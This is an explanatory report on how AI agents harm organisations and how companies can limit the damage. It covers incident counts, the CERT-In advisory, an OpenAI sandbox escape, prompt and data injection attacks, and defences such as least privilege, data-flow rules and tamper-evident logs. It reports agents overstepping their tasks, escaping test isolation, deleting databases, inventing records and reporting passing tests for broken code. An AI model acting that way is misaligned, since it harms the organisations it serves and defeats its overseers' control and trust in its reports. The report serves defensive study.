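Halamish and Tokarev of Cyera tried to count such cases. They collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press, research and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and sort them into groups. The research team then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that mattered to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

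There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The study's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Halamish and Tokarev call the cases verified, but several of their examples are complaints that individual users posted on GitHub. Three supposedly separate cases of agents stuck in a loop each produced a $47,000 bill, so the study may have counted one story more than once. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem, and it launched a product called Agent Guardian a few months later.

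The broad finding is still believable, because Wang and colleagues also found that most of the harmful incidents they counted had no attacker. The examples show how closely an accident can resemble each kind of attack:

| What the agent did without an attacker | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|
| Moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar a unit, between a user's wallets when told only to close one trade | A fraudulent payment |
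| Displayed secret keys from a developer's machine despite instructions not to | Credential theft |
| Invented records, or reported passing tests for broken code | A falsified report |
| Made 2.3 million API calls in one weekend because it was stuck in a loop | Bulk data theft |

Halamish and Tokarev classify 23 incidents as "silent integrity failure", in which nobody can see the damage right away, so the true number is probably higher.

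These accidents make the base-rate problem worse. In the worked example, every alarm came from either a hijacking or a harmless action. In practice, some alarms will come from real damage that the agent caused by mistake. The security team has to stop the damage in either case, but it needs to know the cause before deciding whether to look for an intruder or fix the agent's instructions.

### The CERT-In warning

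In October 2026 the Indian government's cybersecurity agency reported that AI agents had read confidential business records without permission, and that none of the affected organisations had noticed. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes this as India's first official account of such incidents. The agency did not name the firms.

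CERT-In's advisory of 15 October, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, describes agents that belonged to AI developers, who were testing their models on the internet. The models went beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. CERT-In does not report that an attacker was controlling them, though the title could suggest that somebody had hijacked the victims' own agents.

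OpenAI had disclosed a similar case in July. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series promoting Agent Guardian, describes how agents running two of OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face.

In the Indian cases, the models got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code repositories. They also used cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Agents in separate operations found and used the same exposed credential. An organisation that checked only whether each login was valid would have had no reason to investigate.

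The developers found the incidents when they reviewed what their own models had done, and then told CERT-In. They presumably had records of the agents' tasks and actions, while the victims had at most records of logins and data requests. If so, the incidents are good evidence that these actions are hard for the victim to recognise, and easier with a record of what the agent was supposed to do.

These cases don't provide a detection rate, however. CERT-In refers to "multiple" disclosures without giving a number. It also learned of the cases from the developers, so they might not include an organisation that noticed an agent and shut it out.

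The same notice covers a campaign in which criminals used freely available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations for money. CERT-In says these tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Organisations that only partly fixed their weaknesses suffered a larger attack within days. These attackers also used their own agents, so neither part of the notice is evidence that anyone hijacked a company's agent.

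CERT-In considers the underlying weaknesses in all these cases conventional. They included keys left in source code, the histories of public repositories and configuration files, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026).

### Are they really indistinguishable?

Software that examines one action at a time may be unable to tell a coding agent's legitimate work from an attack. The Hacker News calls the two "indistinguishable" to a detection engine in the early stages of an intrusion. But a person who opens ticket 48213 and the attachment can tell that the support assistant's reply was not legitimate work.

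They could start by looking more closely at replies to addresses the company has never contacted before. Unexpected Tor traffic, for example, exposed the UK AI Security Institute's test agent. But a support assistant writes to new customers every day, so flagging every new address would cause many false alarms. This check would also miss data that leaves through a service the company already uses, as happened in EchoLeak and Comment and Control.

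The combination of data and recipient is more informative. Sending account details to a customer is normal, and so is sending something to a new address, but one customer should almost never receive another customer's records. The company could check this automatically by comparing the owner of each of the 40 accounts with the person who filed the ticket. In Trend Micro's demonstration, the support agent posted authentication tokens in a public comment thread, where they never belong. This kind of check needs accurate records of who may see what. An honest reseller would fail it if the company hadn't recorded which accounts the reseller manages.

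An investigator can also compare the action with the assigned task. If ticket 48213 is about a late invoice, the assistant had no reason to send a list of accounts. The cryptocurrency user had asked the agent to close one trade, so transferring nearly the whole balance did not match the request, even though the agent had the access to do it. This comparison would reveal accidents as well as attacks. It works less well for broad tasks such as "sort out this customer's problem", which could justify almost anything.

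These checks need information that an ordinary access log doesn't contain, such as the ticket's text, the data's owner and the user's request. They don't depend on the agent's login or permissions, which would be valid whether or not the action was legitimate.

It is harder to say how well such checks would work in a real company. One of the better measurements is of Lily, which looks for backdoors in software rather than monitoring agents. It detected 90% of backdoors and raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless commits, close to the rates in the worked example. If one commit in 1,000 contained a backdoor, about 31% of Lily's alarms would be real. A company makes far fewer commits than tool calls, so a detector would be more useful at a point that few actions pass through, such as a software release or a large payment, than on every tool call.

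For a hijacked support assistant, the company would need to know how many bad replies a check stops and how many legitimate ones it delays. The alert figures in The Hacker News and the two surveys provide neither number. To count the legitimate replies it would delay, the company could run the check on a month of past tickets without blocking anything. Measuring how many bad replies it stops is harder because the company may have no known hijackings to test it on, and staged attacks may differ from real ones.

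Even a good detector may be too slow. Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey said that detecting and responding to incidents involving agents took hours or days, while the PocketOS database was gone in nine seconds.

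## What limits the damage, and how well does it work?

A company can set limits that work even if no one notices an attack. If the support assistant's account has no permission to delete the customer database, the assistant can't delete it, whether by following a planted instruction or by mistake.

The basic limit is least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that a language model should have no more privileges than whoever is interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Under that rule, the support assistant could open only Marta Nowak's records while working on her ticket. If she had planted instructions in the ticket, the assistant might mishandle her own account, but it couldn't send her the details of 40 other customers.

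To do this, the company would replace the assistant's permanent token with a narrow one for each ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using credentials that expire when the job is finished and checking permissions again at every request. This makes some useful work harder, because an assistant that can open only one customer's records can't detect that thirty customers have the same problem. Companies often give agents broad permissions for reasons like this.

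### Isolated builds and short-lived tokens

In an isolated build environment, a company builds each release on a fresh machine from reviewed source and excludes any file that a less trusted job could have written. This removes connections like the shared cache that exposed Cline's publishing tokens.

The publishing token should last only as long as the build needs it. Cline's attacker probably took a token weeks before using it, and a ten-minute token would have expired by then. An attacker who controls the build could still publish something during those ten minutes. Neither a short-lived token nor a clean build machine stops a backdoor that has passed code review, because the machine will package it with everything else. The company still depends on its reviewers to catch the backdoor, and a second reviewer usually catches part of what the first missed.

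Agents on developers' laptops need isolation too. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a post about the code editor's Copilot assistant, recommends running the agent in a container or a cloud workspace such as Codespaces, where its commands can't reach the rest of the developer's machine. The RoguePilot flaw exposed a token that was already inside a Codespaces workspace, so a company also has to keep powerful credentials out of the isolated space.

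### Approvals the agent can't supply

The payment system can enforce separation of duties by accepting refund approvals only from an account that the assistant can't use. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using separate agents for coordinating, reading and acting, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. It also says designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval. If the assistant decided, an attacker could try to convince it that a £4,000 refund was routine.

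The person approving also needs information that didn't come through the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which an outsider's text passes for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. In one demonstration, three coding agents asked the user for permission before merging a malicious change, but the reasoning they displayed made the change look safe. A developer who opened the change outside the agent could have spotted the problem. For a refund, the confirmation screen could take the amount and recipient directly from the payment provider. For a change of bank details, staff could phone the customer on a number already on file rather than one in the ticket.

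An approval also has to come before the action. In an earlier version of VS Code, the agent saved its edits to disk before the user could choose to keep or undo them. Some settings took effect immediately, so an edit to them could do harm before the user had read it. VS Code has since stopped the agent from editing files outside the project.

People can't check everything this way. Choi and colleagues point out that re-checking changes by hand defeats the purpose of automated review. GitHub lets some tools run without confirmation because approving every call would be tedious. Its post has no figures on how quickly approvers tire, but in *Habituation at the Gate*, the experienced reviewers of agent-written code approved more and commented less.

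It makes sense to save human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises, and to enforce simpler limits in software. For example, the payment system could automatically refuse any refund that exceeds the original payment or goes to a different card.

### Checking reports against their sources

The program that compares the assistant's weekly report with the payment provider's statement needs its own account, and the assistant must not be able to change the program's settings or the statement. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

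The company can also prevent the assistant from overwriting records. To change a refund amount, the assistant would have to add a correction that leaves the original visible. An attacker could still make it add a false correction, but couldn't hide that the figure had changed.

Logs need stronger protection because investigators rely on them once they can no longer trust the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person's approval before any logs are deleted. Either rule would have saved the firewall logs in the agency's scenario about the patching agent.

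A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for running agents on rented servers that includes such a log. Omega encrypts each entry and gives it a steadily increasing number, so it can detect if somebody restores an older copy. Such a log would not make the entry for ticket 48213 more informative unless the company had also recorded what the assistant read.

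### Limits on reading and sending

To prevent data theft, a company can restrict what an agent reads during a task and where it can send information afterward. The support assistant may need both customer records and web pages during a day, but rarely for the same ticket. Software could switch off the assistant's web access as soon as it opens a customer record, then restore access for the next task, which would start without the earlier data. Any other agent that receives the assistant's notes would need the same restriction.

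Defenders often limit outgoing traffic to a list of permitted services. This stops an agent from contacting an attacker's own server, but not from leaking data through a permitted service, as in EchoLeak. Mistakes in implementation can also make the list fail. VS Code's web tool, for example, relied on a list of trusted sites meant for a different feature, and a faulty check accepted sites that weren't on it. The tool now asks the user before it opens a new address.

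A narrower rule could restrict the recipient as well as the service, so that the assistant could send mail only as a reply to whoever filed a ticket. That still wouldn't protect the 40 customers in ticket 48213, because the thief filed that ticket.

### How a data-flow rule blocks a transfer

A data-flow rule is based on both what a message contains and where it is going. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with who may receive it and checks those labels before passing on a tool call.

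Suppose the stranger who filed ticket 48213 has completely deceived the assistant:

1. The ticket arrives. The software identifies the sender from their login, whatever the ticket claims, and marks the text as untrusted.
2. The assistant requests the 40 customer records. The software labels each record with the one customer who may receive it.
3. The assistant combines the records into a list. The list inherits all 40 labels, so only someone entitled to every record may receive it. No customer is.
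4. The assistant asks the mail system to send the list to the stranger. The software compares the recipient with the labels and refuses.

None of this depends on the model recognising the attack. The system stores the labels separately from the text the model reads and writes, so an attacker can't use the model to remove them. Having the model summarise the list doesn't remove the labels either, because the summary inherits them from the records.

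Labels can also record how much the company trusts a piece of data. If a ticket supplies a bank account number, the software can keep that number out of the payment system, even when the model has planned the right steps. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines both kinds of label. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, including its decisions, so if a payment depends on the contents of an untrusted ticket, the payment step counts as untrusted too. The system runs the plan only if it passes this check, and the model cannot revise it.

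SPA treats the user's request as trustworthy. For a support assistant, the company's standing instructions would have to serve as the trusted request, and the ticket would have to be treated as outside material. The company also has to label its data correctly. If an employee marked the customer list as public, the software would not block it.

### Why filters don't set a limit

A filter scans incoming text for planted instructions, and training teaches a model to ignore them. Both make the agent less likely to be deceived, but an attacker who gets past them can still use all of the agent's permissions.

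*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without the filter. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, presumably by blocking harmless text.

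Choi and colleagues found a similar weakness in trained resistance. An agent running GPT-5.2 with no extra defences fell for 0.2% of 935 planted instructions but 49.1% of 108 attacks that used false data. A commercial-style filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, detected about a third of the planted instructions and none of the false data. A second AI model, which judged whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person but gave the right reason for only one.

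Companies can also reduce the risk by giving agents more precise instructions. For example, "Refund invoice 311 in full" is probably safer than "sort out this customer's problem". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when the request was fully specified. The groups were small, but the other types of task generally showed the same pattern.

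### What the limits cost

Two studies, one by Choi and colleagues and the other by Girrens and Wang, used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Choi and colleagues tested two existing systems: Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, and CaMeL, which enforces data-flow rules. The table shows each result without the rules and then with them.

| Rules | Tested by | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
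|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules (Progent) | Choi and colleagues | 49.1% → 22.2% | 86.5% → 81.4% |
| Strict data-flow rules (CaMeL) | Choi and colleagues | 49.1% → 0% | 86.5% → 36.5% |
| Data-flow rules (SPA), single requests | Girrens and Wang | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| Data-flow rules (SPA), series of linked requests | Girrens and Wang | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |

CaMeL's strict rules stopped every attack but cut the number of tasks the agent completed by more than half. Progent kept most of the agent's usefulness but let through more than a fifth of the attacks, because its policies didn't always cover the detail the attacker had falsified. A less strict version of CaMeL let through 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug in the software that enforces the rules, which dropped the labels when a second model extracted values from untrusted text.

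SPA's rules stopped only four of 949 attacks, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all the others. The rules also reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The 0.2% in the last row seems to be a scoring error, because AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans.

The lost tasks are a more serious problem. In the single-request test, SPA's checks rejected about 53% of runs, usually because the plan would have used outside data in a trusted action. Much legitimate work uses outside data this way. For example, an employee who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants it to use the account number on the invoice. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each detail of an action, or letting the system trust a value once an explicit check has confirmed it, but they haven't measured how many tasks this would recover.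 They also used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so a stronger one might complete more tasks.

### Omega and A2AS

Omega uses a program outside the agent to check every tool call against a written policy. A policy can name the permitted servers and files, cap the number of calls or require the user's confirmation. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack with simulated tools. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. However, stopping one kind, which included altered payments, depends on the user refusing when asked for confirmation. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time needed for a model request.

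The policy also helped the agent do its work during an attack. With GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call 99% of the time under normal conditions. This fell to 71.2% when the agent had read malicious text, but only to 81% when the policy was active. When the policy blocked a call, the model had a chance to try something else.

Bodea and colleagues didn't measure how much the policy disrupts ordinary work when nobody is attacking, which is the drawback that matters most to a company. They also wrote the policies for the attacks they tested, so the zeros are weak evidence about attacks that a company hasn't anticipated. Their prototype lacked the hardware separation that is supposed to protect the policy program from the agents.

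*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes five controls. In one, software enforces a certificate that lists what an agent may do. The other four work mainly by adding to the text the model reads: tags around outside content, security reminders, company rules, and hashes that reveal whether a message has changed. The hashes can't detect a malicious ticket that arrives unaltered.

Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the reminders and rules differently, and that a badly written certificate can create a false sense of security. They write that the reminders significantly reduce successful attacks, but they give no measurements and leave benchmarking to later work. The certificates are the most promising part for limiting damage because they apply least privilege and don't rely on the model's judgment.

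### Revocation and recovery

A company that discovers a hijacked agent has to cut off its access quickly. Binance lost time during the theft because it had no procedure ready. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of every agent and its keys, and refusing any key that isn't in it. Removing one entry could then shut the agent out of every service that checks the registry. Staff should also replace any other credentials the agent could read, since the attacker may have copied them, and test that the old ones no longer work.

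Next, the company has to find everything the agent changed. As Cline's did, the search should go back to the earliest date the attacker could have got in, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. Investigators should take the list of actions from the systems that received them, such as the code host and the payment provider, because the agent's own report of what it did may be false. This is much easier if the agent has its own identity. If it shared an employee's login, somebody has to separate the agent's actions from the employee's by hand.

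| Harm | Where to look | How to repair it | What may be beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered code | Commits, workflow files, caches and published packages | Rebuild from a trusted version and withdraw bad releases | Damage on machines that ran the bad release |
| False approval | Payment, purchasing and access records | Recall payments and remove access, including any access the intruder granted to others | Money that has moved on |
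| Falsified report | Differences between the company's records and outside statements | Restore the records and recalculate the reports | Decisions based on the false figures |
| Data theft | Records of what the agent read and sent | Replace exposed credentials and warn the people affected | The secrecy of the data |

Investigators also have to find everything that each change affected. If the assistant hid £9,000 of refunds in March, correcting the sales database won't correct a budget that the finance manager based on the March total. Another agent may have acted on the same figure.

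The company must also check the agent's saved notes and unanswered tickets before restarting the agent. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that stores a malicious invoice on Monday and on Tuesday receives a request to pay it. New tokens wouldn't prevent that payment.

Restoring a backup is quicker than reversing changes one by one, but it also erases the legitimate work done since the backup was made. The backup has to be stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't work; at PocketOS, the agent's command deleted the backups along with the database. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions that a company can return to and rehearsing the response to an incident, though it gives no figures on how much time or data this saves.

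Some losses can't be repaired, so a company also has to decide which jobs to give an agent. David C writes in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. Its joint guidance in May was stricter and recommended agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the hypothetical software company should not have given one assistant access to its code, refunds and all its customers' records.
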